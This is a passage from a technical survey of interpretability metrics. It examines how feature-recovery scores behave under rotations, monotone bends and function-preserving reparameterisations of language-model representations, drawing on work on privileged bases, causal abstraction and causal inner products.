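There is less reason to expect special axes in language models, because their main pathway between layers, the *residual stream*, doesn't pass through a function such as ReLU unit by unit. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, rotated the residual streams of 12 models from six families, including GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2 and the non-transformer Mamba. For each dimension of a target, they found the model unit with the largest absolute correlation on one set of inputs and measured that pair's correlation on new inputs. The targets were other language models, brain scans of people reading, and linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The method is semi-matching, which is biased towards large networks, but the bias affects native and rotated axes alike, so the difference between them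 is still meaningful.

| Target | Native axes | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models (627 sentences) | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses, first experiment (384 sentences) | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses, second experiment (243 sentences) | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. Native axes did better in all 12 pairings of language models, and they did better for all 12 models in both brain experiments. They also did better on all five groups of linguistic properties, by margins ranging from 0.018 for syntax to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people perceive a word's meaning through each sense. This held for 9 to 12 of the 12 models, depending on the group.

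De Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation that gave the highest score. It beat the native axes for every model and every target. The margin was wide when the targets were other models or linguistic properties, and smaller for the brain data. They call the native axes *partially canonical*, meaning that they are neither arbitrary nor the best available. They also report that the native axes come much closer to the optimum in image and sound networks.

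The distance to the optimum is easy to misread, because for a single yes-or-no property the best rotation can align one axis with the best linear probe. The optimum is then roughly the performance of a full linear probe, so any property that the model spreads over several units will leave a gap. De Varda and colleagues checked whether the gap depended on choosing a new rotation for each property, and found that one rotation shared across all 16 tasks did equally well. But 16 tasks are few compared with the hundreds of axes available, and one rotation might not work as well for a longer list.

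Most of the effect seems to come from training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed and data order, the advantage of native axes was 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after about 60 billion tokens. Adam, the usual training algorithm, is one suspected cause because it scales each weight's update separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

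*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that axes recur in networks with nonlinear units because hard tasks leave few good solutions, so networks that solve them end up matching even in their single units. De Varda and colleagues point out that such explanations don't predict special axes in the residual stream, where no nonlinear function acts on each unit. They suggest that the stream may inherit its axes from nonlinear units elsewhere in the model.

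### What a fall proves

A fall under rotation shows that the original axes are special for the score in question. Whether they are the right concepts depends on the factors that someone supplied. Suppose a colleague prefers to describe the objects by two blends,

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt2},$$

and computes MCC against $u$ and $v$. The encoder at 45 degrees now gets a perfect 1, and rotating it back to pure shape and colour lowers its score to 0.707. Both researchers see a fall, each from a different starting point.

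Agreement between networks doesn't show that an axis is interpretable either. De Varda and colleagues separate the claim that an axis recurs across systems from the claim that it matches an interpretable property, and either can be true without the other. For example, two networks may share a unit that responds to a mixture nobody has a word for. Khosla and Williams observe that most hidden units have no meaning people can identify, yet still matter to the network's performance.

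A random rotation is also a weak baseline. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, each rotated axis blends all the original units with weights of about 0.03, so a unit that is slightly selective for a concept can outscore it. A unit in a language model may respond to many unrelated things and still pass the test.

Finally, a few extreme inputs can make a score fall after rotation. De Varda and colleagues found that in most of their models, the first token of a text, and sometimes the last, had activations orders of magnitude larger than the others. These tokens inflated the advantage of the native axes, so the researchers removed them before averaging. An auditor who skips that step may mistake the location of a model's largest activations for evidence of how it represents concepts.

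## Testing a score by stretching and bending single variables

Rotating a representation mixes the factors, whereas stretching and bending keep each code tied to the same factor but make its scale uneven. The test replaces every code $c_i$ with $h_i(c_i)$, where each $h_i$ is smooth and invertible, and computes the score again. Under the matching rule, a score for elementwise recovery must not change. Scores for recovery up to rescaling and for affine claims must fall unless every $h_i$ is a straight line.

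The test also applies to factors, because their scale is often arbitrary. One data set might record a ball's size as its radius and another as its volume, which is proportional to the cube of the radius.

### A factor and its cube

Let $z$ be a standard normal factor and let its code be $c = z^3$. The averages of $z^2$, $z^4$ and $z^6$ are 1, 3 and 15, so

$$\operatorname{corr}(z, z^3) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z^4]}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z)\operatorname{Var}(z^3)}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{15}} \approx 0.775.$$

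Linear $R^2$ is the square of this, 0.6. The best linear prediction is $\hat z = 0.2c$, which gives 0.2 when the factor is 1 and 5.4 when it is 3. Spearman correlation stays at 1. (Some definitions also require a smooth inverse, which rules out the cube, since its inverse is infinitely steep at zero. The function $z + z^3$ meets that requirement too and has a correlation of $4/\sqrt{22} \approx 0.853$.)

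Stronger bends lower the correlation further. If $c = e^{az}$, the correlation is $a/\sqrt{e^{a^2} - 1}$, which is 0.76 for $a = 1$, 0.27 for $a = 2$ and 0.03 for $a = 3$. Pearson MCC can therefore be close to zero even when every code determines its factor exactly.

Intermediate values of MCC are ambiguous. In the running example, MCC is 0.775 both when the codes are the cubes of shape and colour and when they are shape and colour rotated by 39 degrees. DCI disentanglement with a linear probe separates the two cases. It is 1 for the cubes, because the best prediction of shape uses only the cube of shape, and 0.01 for the rotated codes.

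Cubing the codes does not change the accuracy of sparse probing with $k = 1$, because $c > a$ exactly when $c^3 > a^3$, so the classifier only has to move its threshold from $a$ to $a^3$. With two or more latents the accuracy can change, because cubing can turn a straight boundary between the classes into a curved one.

### Why mutual information stays the same

Write $u = h(c)$. Stretching an interval spreads the same probability over a greater length, so the density of $u$ is $p(c)/|h'(c)|$, and the joint density of $u$ and $z$ is $p(c, z)/|h'(c)|$. The derivative cancels in the ratio that defines mutual information:

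$$I(u; z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(c,z)/|h'(c)|}{\big(p(c)/|h'(c)|\big)\,p(z)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(c,z)}{p(c)\,p(z)}\right] = I(c; z).$$

A shorter argument also covers discrete variables. By the *data processing inequality*, a function of a variable cannot contain more information about a second variable than the original does, so $I(h(c); z) \le I(c; z)$. Applying $h^{-1}$ to $h(c)$ gives the reverse inequality, so the two are equal. In the running example at 30 degrees, the first code contains 0.69 nats of information about shape. Cubing the code leaves this value unchanged, although it lowers the code's correlation with shape from 0.87 to 0.67.

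### What bins and entropies do to the result

The invariance is lost if evaluators sort the codes into equal-width bins before computing mutual information. Suppose a factor takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability, which gives it 2 bits of entropy, and the evaluator uses four bins. If the code equals the factor, each value has its own bin and the measured information is 2 bits. If the code is the factor cubed, its values are 1, 8, 27 and 64 and each bin is 15.75 wide, so 1 and 8 share a bin and the measured information falls to 1.5 bits. With codes of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, three values share a bin and the measured information falls to 0.81 bits. If no other code carries information about the factor, the factor's contribution to MIG falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.41.

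Binning probably also explains why MIG was 0.88 for the squared codes in Zhang and Sugiyama's test functions. Their factors took the values 0, 0.1, …, 1. With twenty equal-width bins, the squares of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 all fall in the first bin, and MIG is 0.875.

Bins with equal numbers of samples avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the values. They matter most for long-tailed codes. For example, if the cubes of a standard normal factor run from −60 to 60 and the evaluator uses ten equal-width bins, about 98 per cent of the samples fall in the middle two.

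Dividing by the factor's entropy, as MIG does, causes a different problem. For a discrete factor it is harmless, since relabelling the values doesn't change their probabilities. But the entropy of a continuous factor depends on its scale:

$$H(h(z)) = H(z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln|h'(z)|\big].$$

Cubing a standard normal factor $z$ lowers its entropy from 1.42 to 1.25 nats. If the data set records the cube instead of $z$, with the same codes and objects, the normalised gap for a 10-degree rotation therefore rises from 1.22 to 1.39. If it records $z/10$, the entropy is −0.88 nats and the normalised gap is about −2.

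### Rényi's seven postulates

Statisticians had faced the same choice long before neural networks. Rényi (1959), in *On Measures of Dependence*, proposed seven postulates for any measure of how strongly two variables depend on each other:

- A: It exists for every pair of variables, provided neither is constant.
- B: Swapping the two variables doesn't change it.
- C: It lies between 0 and 1.
- D: It is 0 if and only if the variables are independent.
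- E: It is 1 if either variable is a function of the other.
- F: Passing each variable through a one-to-one map of the real line onto itself doesn't change it.
- G: For jointly normal variables, it equals the absolute value of their correlation.

Postulate F is a stricter form of the bending test because it also includes maps with jumps. A smooth invertible function on the real line always rises or always falls, so a score can pass the bending test by depending only on the order of the values. Schweizer and Wolff (1981) explain this in *On Nonparametric Measures of Dependence for Random Variables* using the *copula*, which is in effect the joint distribution of two variables after each value is replaced by its rank. Strictly increasing functions leave the copula unchanged, and Spearman correlation depends only on the copula.

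Rényi compared several measures in use at the time. The *correlation ratio* of $z$ on $c$ is the standard deviation of the best prediction of $z$ from $c$, by any function, divided by the standard deviation of $z$. Its square is the $R^2$ of a probe with unlimited flexibility. The *maximal correlation* is the highest correlation between any functions $f(z)$ and $g(c)$. Linfoot's measure is $\sqrt{1 - e^{-2I}}$, where $I$ is the mutual information in nats. For normal variables with correlation $r$, it equals $|r|$, as G requires. The entries for Spearman correlation and mutual information below follow from the definitions.

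| Measure | Postulates met | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Pearson correlation | B, C, G | 0 for $z$ and $5z^3 - 3z$, with $z$ uniform from −1 to 1 |
| Absolute Spearman correlation | A, B, C, and F for monotone maps | 0 for a standard normal $z$ and $z^2$ |
| Correlation ratio, larger of the two directions | B, C, E, G | 0 for the coordinates of a random point in a disc |
| Mutual information | A (if infinity counts as a value), B, D, F | no upper limit |
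| Linfoot's measure | A, B, C, D, F, G | 0.87 for a coin flip and an exact copy of it |
| Maximal correlation | all seven | none |

Rényi says Linfoot's measure has all seven properties, whereas Bell (1962), in *Mutual Information and Maximal Correlation as Measures of Dependence*, says only maximal correlation has all seven. Bell is right, because Linfoot's measure reaches 1 only when the information is infinite. A fair coin flip and its copy share $\ln 2$ nats, so the measure gives $\sqrt{1 - 1/4} \approx 0.87$, although property E requires 1.

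Maximal correlation meets every postulate, but it isn't a good score for features. Suppose a code is positive for objects more elongated than average and negative for the rest, but its magnitude is random. The maximal correlation of this code with shape is 1, because $f$ and $g$ can reduce both variables to their signs. The code loses nearly everything about shape, so for a score of informativeness this is a false positive. Rényi noted that the measure can reach 1 without either variable determining the other, and thought that forbidding this would be too restrictive.

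### Folds and circles

A code that folds its factor, such as $c = z^2$, is outside the elementwise class because it loses the sign. Its score should fall, but not to zero. If $z$ is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, its entropy is 2.32 bits, of which $z^2$ retains 1.52. Pearson and Spearman correlation are both 0, which is too low. Postulate E requires a value of 1 because $z^2$ is a function of $z$, but this is too high because $z$ is not a function of $z^2$. Mutual information divided by the factor's entropy gives 0.66, the fraction of the entropy that the code retains.

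Circular factors are harder because any single continuous code $f(\varphi)$ for an angle $\varphi$ gives some pair of different angles the same value. The difference $f(\varphi) - f(\varphi + 180°)$ changes sign as $\varphi$ moves halfway round the circle, so it must be zero at some angle, and that angle and its opposite have the same code. Distinguishing every angle takes at least two continuous codes, such as $\sin\varphi$ and $\cos\varphi$.

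Common scores penalise this representation. If angles are uniform and the data set records them from −180 to 180 degrees, their correlation is 0.78 with the sine and 0 with the cosine, and linear $R^2$ from both codes is 0.61. Moving the arbitrary zero mark by 45 degrees gives each code an absolute correlation of 0.55, so the factor's contribution to MCC drops from 0.78 to 0.55. With four equally likely positions on the circle, each code carries 1.5 of the 2 bits of information about the angle, so the factor's MIG is zero.

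An evaluator who knows that a factor is circular can replace it with its sine and cosine before computing $R^2$, which is then 1 for these codes wherever the zero mark is. Judging the two codes as a pair also works, but it drops the requirement of one code per factor. The issue arises in real networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix.

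### Arguments against full invariance

A score that does not change at all under bending also has drawbacks. Suppose a factor is a whole number from 00 to 99 and the code swaps its digits, so that 37 becomes 73. The map is one-to-one, so mutual information is at its maximum and postulate F requires the same score as for an exact copy. The correlation is only $20/101 \approx 0.20$, which better reflects how hard it would be to use the code as a measure of size.

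Invariance can also make a score discontinuous. *Four simple axioms of dependence measures* proves that a measure cannot be continuous if it is defined for all bounded non-constant variables and is invariant under every one-to-one map. Continuity means that nearly identical joint distributions have nearly identical scores. Maximal correlation, for example, is not continuous. Let two variables be independent and lie between 0 and 1, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ both equal 100. Functions that pick out the value 100 make the maximal correlation 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is, but at $\varepsilon = 0$ it is 0. A few tokens with extreme activations, which occur in many language models, could produce the same effect. The theorem doesn't apply to Spearman correlation, which is invariant only under monotone maps.

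**Usable information.** Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the user's abilities part of the definition. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, each of which turns a code into a probability distribution over the factor. The family must also allow a predictor to ignore the code. Then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(c \to z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f[\varnothing](z)\big] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f[c](z)\big],$$

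where $\varnothing$ means that the predictor has no code to use. In words, usable information is how much the code reduces the best achievable prediction loss within the family. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If it contains linear predictions with normal errors of variance one half, the result is linear $R^2$ times the variance of the factor. For the cube of a standard normal factor it is 0.6, and applying a cube root to the code raises it to 1.

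Computation can therefore increase usable information, although by the data processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader without the key can use almost none of its information, but with unlimited computation the message is as informative as the plain text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the distinction to representations that encode their target in a highly nonlinear form. A restricted family also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove error bounds that typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, whereas estimates of mutual information are unreliable in high dimensions.

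The definition also shows which transformations leave a probe-based score unchanged. Let $t$ be an invertible transformation of the codes, and suppose that composing any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ with $t$ or $t^{-1}$ gives another predictor in $\mathcal{V}$. Then $c$ and $t(c)$ allow the same predictions, so they contain the same usable information. Linear predictors have this property for affine maps. Decision trees of a fixed depth have it for monotone bends of single codes, because the test $c > a$ becomes $h(c) > h(a)$. The family of all predictors has it for every invertible map. The choice of probe family therefore determines which codes count as equivalent.

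**Explicitness.** Eastwood and colleagues compute their explicitness score from the curve of test loss against probe capacity. For capacities $\kappa_1 < \dots < \kappa_T$, let $A$ be the area between this curve and the lowest loss the code allows, up to the capacity where it reaches that loss. Then

$$E = 1 - \frac{A}{\tfrac12(\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(\ell^b - \ell^*)},$$

where $\ell^b$ is the loss of a baseline that ignores the codes and $\ell^*$ is the best possible loss. $E$ is 1 when $A = 0$, and 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from baseline to best.

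A linear probe on the cubed code has a squared error of 0.4. Suppose a medium probe reduces this to 0.1 and a large one to 0, and the three probes have capacities 1, 2 and 3. The area is $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3$ and the denominator is 1, so $E = 0.7$. The unbent code scores 1. A code of pure noise also scores 1, because no probe improves on the simplest one, so $E$ is meaningful only alongside informativeness.

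Eastwood and colleagues prove that the combination of scores identifies the kind of transformation that relates the codes to the factors. They assume as many codes as factors, a linear first probe, and an importance measure that is zero only for codes the probe doesn't use. If disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness are all 1, the codes equal the factors up to order and sign, once every variable is scaled to variance 1. If only explicitness is below 1, the codes equal the factors up to order and a separate transformation of each variable. If informativeness and explicitness are 1 but the other two are not, the codes are an invertible linear mixture of the factors. Cubed codes and rotated codes therefore differ in these four scores, even when they have the same MCC.

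The profile depends on the probe. In tests on photographs of a robot arm, an artificial representation made by linearly mixing the seven true factors had an explicitness of 1.0 with neural-network probes, the simplest of which is linear, but 0.72 with random forests, which examine one code at a time. Bending single variables, by contrast, affects a linear probe but barely affects a random forest whose capacity is measured by tree depth.

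Measuring capacity is another weak point. For neural networks, Eastwood and colleagues count only the parameters beyond those of a linear probe, so a large representation starts with a more powerful probe without the added capacity being counted. Raw pixels scored 0.82 this way, above the 0.71 for a VAE's ten codes. Switching between linear and logarithmic capacity scales left the ranking mostly intact, except for raw pixels.

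Across 30 representations, the score's correlation with performance on 14 downstream tasks was 0.96 for neural-network probes and 0.88 for forests. This is evidence for the score, but a high correlation was likely because the tasks were to predict either weighted sums of the factors or whether a factor exceeded its median. Both are easy when the factors are easy to read from the representation.

### Bending all the codes together

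The tests above bend codes one at a time. A nonlinear map that acts on all codes jointly can mix the factors beyond recognition, as in Hyvärinen and Pajunen's construction. Sutter and colleagues studied how allowing such maps affects *causal abstraction*, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

The test runs the network on a base input and a source input, and passes a layer's activations through an invertible *alignment map*. In the base input's mapped activations, it replaces the coordinates that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables with those from the source. It then maps the result back and runs the rest of the network. The *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is how often the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement.

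Their theorem is that some alignment map gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer maps two inputs to the same activations.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
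- The network already solves the task.

The proof relies on each input producing distinct activations in a layer. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from its activations, write the algorithm's variable into one coordinate and store the earlier variables in spare ones. After a replacement, the inverse map must return activations that lead to the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting. They also acknowledge that the third assumption can fail in theory, since some networks cannot produce every output.

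Their experiments include untrained networks, which the theorem does not cover because they violate its fifth assumption. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors match, where pairs match if both contain equal vectors or both contain unequal vectors. In a small trained network, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier layers. This difference, which looks like information about where the network computes the comparison, disappeared with nonlinear maps. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80 per cent even on randomly initialised networks.

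The other task was to name the recipient at the end of a sentence in which one person gives something to another. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Nonlinear maps reached perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, while a linear map came close only once the model had learned the task. In the comparison task, the maps failed to align the model with an algorithm that copies the first vector, and IIA stayed at about 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps having too little capacity.

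A feature score that is unchanged by every joint invertible map can measure only the information in the layer as a whole. If no two inputs share the same activations, the layer determines every factor, so even an untrained network gets the maximum score.

One possible defence is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed, although it had worked on unseen sentences with familiar names. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also look to generalisation and prediction. They connect the question of which maps to allow to older "triviality arguments" in philosophy, which hold that loose mapping rules let almost any physical system count as performing almost any computation. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in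 Mechanistic Interpretability* responds to Sutter and colleagues by proposing that linguistic theory should limit which variables and rules researchers look for. That would narrow the set of hypotheses, but a flexible map could still fit a wrong one.

Sutter and colleagues advise restricting the map to linear functions when there is reason to think the features are linear. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can still mislead. In a hypothetical model, one direction encodes the gender of a sentence's subject but affects nothing, while another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Gender is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the verb coordinate is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The base sentence about a man is at $(-2, -1)$, and the source sentence about a woman is at $(2, -1)$. Replacing the base's component along the 45-degree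 direction with the source's moves the base to $(0, 1)$, and the verb becomes plural. Gender then appears to control the verb, although the model never uses it to do so. The 2026 experiments found such features in pretrained language models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

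## Testing a score against changes of network coordinates that preserve the output

The tests so far change the codes and leave the network unchanged. A *function-preserving reparameterisation* changes the coordinates inside the network and adjusts its weights so that every output stays the same. This can produce many networks that compute the same function but have different values in their hidden layers. If a score differs between two of these networks, it depends on something other than that function.

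### Turning one layer and undoing it in the next

Suppose a layer holds the vector $h$ and the next layer computes $Wh$. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, replaces $h$ by $Dh$, where $D$ is any invertible matrix, and $W$ by $WD^{-1}$. The output stays the same because

$$(WD^{-1})(Dh) = Wh.$$

For example, let $h = (3, 4)$ and let the next layer add the two entries, so $W = (1, 1)$ and the output is 7. Rotating $h$ 90° anticlockwise gives $(-4, 3)$. The weights that compensate for this rotation are $(-1, 1)$, and the output is still $4 + 3 = 7$.

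Networks also contain nonlinear steps, which limit the choice of $D$. In a transformer, each block reads the residual stream through a normalisation step and adds its result back. *RMSNorm* divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length. A rotation (here including reflections) preserves length, so rotating before or after this division gives the same result. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The order generally matters for this step, but we can first absorb the gains into the weight matrices that follow. Any rotation is then allowed. As *ARO* (2026) explains, the same rotation must go into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, from the embeddings to the output layer.

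*LayerNorm* subtracts the mean of the entries before rescaling, so it treats the direction $(1, \dots, 1)$ differently from the others. It maps both $(3, 4)$ and its quarter-turn $(-4, 3)$ to $(-1, 1)$, whereas normalising $(3, 4)$ first and then turning it gives $(-1, -1)$. Only rotations that keep the all-ones direction fixed preserve the output. With two coordinates, these are the identity and the swap. With $d$ coordinates, they include every rotation of the $d - 1$ directions perpendicular to it.

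For ReLU units, $\text{ReLU}(bx) = b\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ whenever $b$ is positive, so we can multiply a unit's input by $b$ and divide its outgoing weights by $b$ without changing the network's output. We can also reorder the units, but we can't mix them.

Attention layers allow more changes of coordinates. They compare a *query* vector and a *key* vector using only their dot product, so multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix preserves the output if the keys are multiplied by its inverse transpose. Position encodings inside the attention layer can restrict which matrices work. The same change works for the vectors that a language model multiplies together to predict the next word.

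| Place in the network | Changes that preserve the output | Do they preserve cosines? | Do they keep single axes apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | all rotations | yes | no |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | rotations that fix the all-ones direction | yes | no |
| ReLU units | reordering and positive rescaling | no | yes |
| Queries and keys | any invertible matrix, with compensation | no | no |
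| Final context and word vectors | any invertible matrix, with compensation | no | no |

### Privileged bases

A *privileged basis* is a set of coordinate axes that differ systematically from random directions. ReLU units have one by design. The residual stream should not have one, since any rotation would serve equally well, yet in trained models it does. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rule out layer normalisation and finite numerical precision as causes and tentatively attribute the basis to Adam's separate scaling of each weight's update. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* replicates the result in a language model with 12 million parameters and reports that the privileged basis disappeared when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.

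*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) describes the mechanism more precisely. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs reorders or flips Adam's updates in the same way, but a general rotation of the coordinates does not simply rotate the updates. In a matrix-fitting problem, a general rotation changed Adam's result by about a third of the result's size, while gradient descent gave the same result up to rounding error. The rotation did not make the fit systematically better or worse.

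These findings explain how the residual stream can have special axes that its function doesn't require. The small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for native axes is therefore a property of the trained weights, and rotating the model can remove it without changing any output.

### What the criterion requires

A score said to describe a model's function must be the same for every form of the model that computes that function. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe the changes that an architecture permits as a floor, so a researcher may demand invariance under more changes than these but not fewer. A score meant only to describe one particular set of weights, or how Adam shaped them, doesn't need to meet this criterion.

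Yao and colleagues split the requirement in two. Let $\phi$ be the representation, $g$ a permitted change, $F$ the procedure that extracts a feature, and $P$ the statement made about that feature. Then

$$F(g \cdot \phi) = g \cdot F(\phi), \qquad P(g \cdot m) = P(m),$$

where $m$ stands for any feature that $F$ could return. The procedure must be equivariant and the statement invariant. For example, the difference between the average activations with and without a concept is a direction $v$, and it becomes $Dv$ under any invertible linear change. The leading principal component (the direction of greatest variance) follows a rotation in this way but generally doesn't follow a stretch, which can make a different direction the one with the greatest variance.

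The earlier rotation test, in which a score for single codes had to fall, kept the features on the axes. Here they move with the coordinates, so the two requirements are consistent. At 0 degrees, the running example has shape along the direction $(1, 0)$. We then rotate the layer by 45 degrees. If the feature moves with the coordinates, its direction becomes $(0.71, -0.71)$. Reading the codes along it gives $0.71c_1 - 0.71c_2 = z_1$, which is still pure shape, so MCC stays at 1. If the feature stays on the first axis, we read $c_1$ instead, and MCC falls to 0.707, as in the earlier test. The second calculation scores a different feature, so its lower value is not a defect.

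To carry a sparse autoencoder over to the new coordinates, Yao and colleagues multiply its decoder by $D$ and its encoder by $D^{-1}$ and adjust the biases. This leaves every latent's activation unchanged on every input, so any score computed only from those activations, such as the DCI scores or sparse probing, passes the test automatically. Scores that use distances or angles may still change. The reconstruction error stays the same for all inputs only if $D$ is a rotation. The same condition applies to the cosines in the version of MCC that *SynthSAEBench* uses to compare decoder directions. Retraining the autoencoder after the change also tests the training procedure, and Adam may find different latents even when the change is a rotation.

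Single coordinates of the residual stream are harder to defend as features than single ReLU units. Suppose someone claims that coordinate 512 represents French. After a rotation that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, coordinate 512 holds a mixture of the old coordinates. The same claim about a ReLU unit would still hold after any permitted change, because those changes only renumber or rescale the unit.

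### Cosine similarity after a rotation and a shear

Researchers often judge how closely two features are related by the cosine of the angle between their directions. A rotation preserves this cosine, but other permitted changes do not. The shear $(x, y) \mapsto (x + y,\, y)$ leaves $(1, 0)$ in place and moves $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$. The cosine between the two directions rises from 0 to

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0 \times 1}{1 \times \sqrt2} \approx 0.707.$$

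We can apply this shear to the queries of an attention head if we apply $(x, y) \mapsto (x,\, y - x)$ to its keys. The dot product of a query $(q_1, q_2)$ and a key $(k_1, k_2)$ is unchanged, because $(q_1 + q_2)k_1 + q_2(k_2 - k_1) = q_1k_1 + q_2k_2$. Yao and colleagues conclude that no angle measured with a fixed inner product is a property of the model's function at those places. The problem is milder for ReLU units. The directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ have a cosine of 0.71, which rises to 0.995 if we multiply the first unit by 10.

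The shear also distinguishes probes from directions, which code stores in the same way. A probe that reads $x$ has weights $(1, 0)$, and the direction that raises $x$ is also $(1, 0)$, so their cosine is 1. After the shear, the direction is still $(1, 0)$, but the probe needs weights $(1, -1)$ to recover $x$ from $(x + y, y)$, so their cosine falls to 0.707. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert probes into directions consistently under all invertible linear changes of coordinates unless it uses additional structure, such as an inner product.

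Cain measured the effect on small image classifiers by inserting a matrix before the final layer and its inverse into that layer's weights. On handwritten digits, all predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between pairs of images changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change, and the number of shared neighbours divided by the number in either set was 0.72. This means that about 8.4 of the ten neighbours were shared, so about 16 per cent changed, not the 28 per cent that Cain reports. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the cosine changed less, by 0.05 on average, and the neighbour overlap was nearly the same.

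Cain's conclusion that representations are defined only up to an invertible linear map is too broad for a fixed architecture. Applying a general matrix after a ReLU, for instance, requires an extra linear layer. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for its own check, which rescales the residual stream by a different positive factor at each depth. The rescaled network computes the same function, but a standard transformer can't implement it. The check is still useful for testing a claim about the function. It showed that a learned readout with a bias has to be refitted after rescaling, because the bias doesn't scale with the activations. The check also had to run at 32-bit precision, because rounding at 16 bits caused a drift of about 3 per cent.

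### Whitening and the causal inner product

One remedy is to choose standard coordinates before measuring angles. *Whitening* multiplies the centred activations by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, so that every direction has variance 1. This amounts to replacing the dot product of $u$ and $v$ with $u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$. If an invertible matrix $D$ changes the coordinates, the covariance becomes $D\Sigma D^\top$, and

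$$(Du)^\top (D\Sigma D^\top)^{-1}(Dv) = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v.$$

The new cosines therefore stay the same under every invertible linear change of coordinates. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) notes that whitened data remain whitened after any rotation. Whitening makes angles comparable, but because it doesn't single out any axes, it can't show which individual codes stand for concepts. The angles also depend on the inputs used to estimate $\Sigma$.

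Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive a similar inner product from meaning. They study next-word models of the form that Roeder and colleagues analysed, in which training can determine the context vectors and the word vectors $\gamma(y)$ only up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can change the angles between vectors, so Park and colleagues fix the angles with a *causal inner product*, under which any two *causally separable* concepts have orthogonal directions. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely and independently, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, since a word can't undergo both changes at once.

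Finding the inner product directly would require knowing the directions of many concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that the values of two separable concepts are nearly independent for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. This assumption leads to the formula $u^\top\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}v$, where the covariance is taken over the vocabulary.

A vocabulary of four words shows how it works. Put "king" at $(0,0)$, "queen" at $(1,0)$, "roi" at $(0,1)$ and "reine" at $(1,1)$, so that gender and language are orthogonal. The shear moves the words to $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$. The gender direction is still $(1,0)$, the language direction is now $(1,1)$, and their ordinary cosine is 0.707. The covariance and its inverse are

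$$\text{Cov}(\gamma) = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} = 4\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The causal inner product of the two directions is $4(1 - 1) = 0$, so they are orthogonal again.

The same matrix converts a word direction into a steering vector, which researchers add to the context vector to change the output. Multiplying the gender direction by this matrix gives $(4, -4)$, which points along $(1, -1)$. Adding $(1, -1)$ to the context raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1 and leaves those of "roi" against "king" unchanged. Adding the gender direction $(1, 0)$ would raise both log-odds. Park and colleagues prove this link between word directions and steering vectors in general, provided enough separable concepts exist, and support it with experiments on LLaMA-2.

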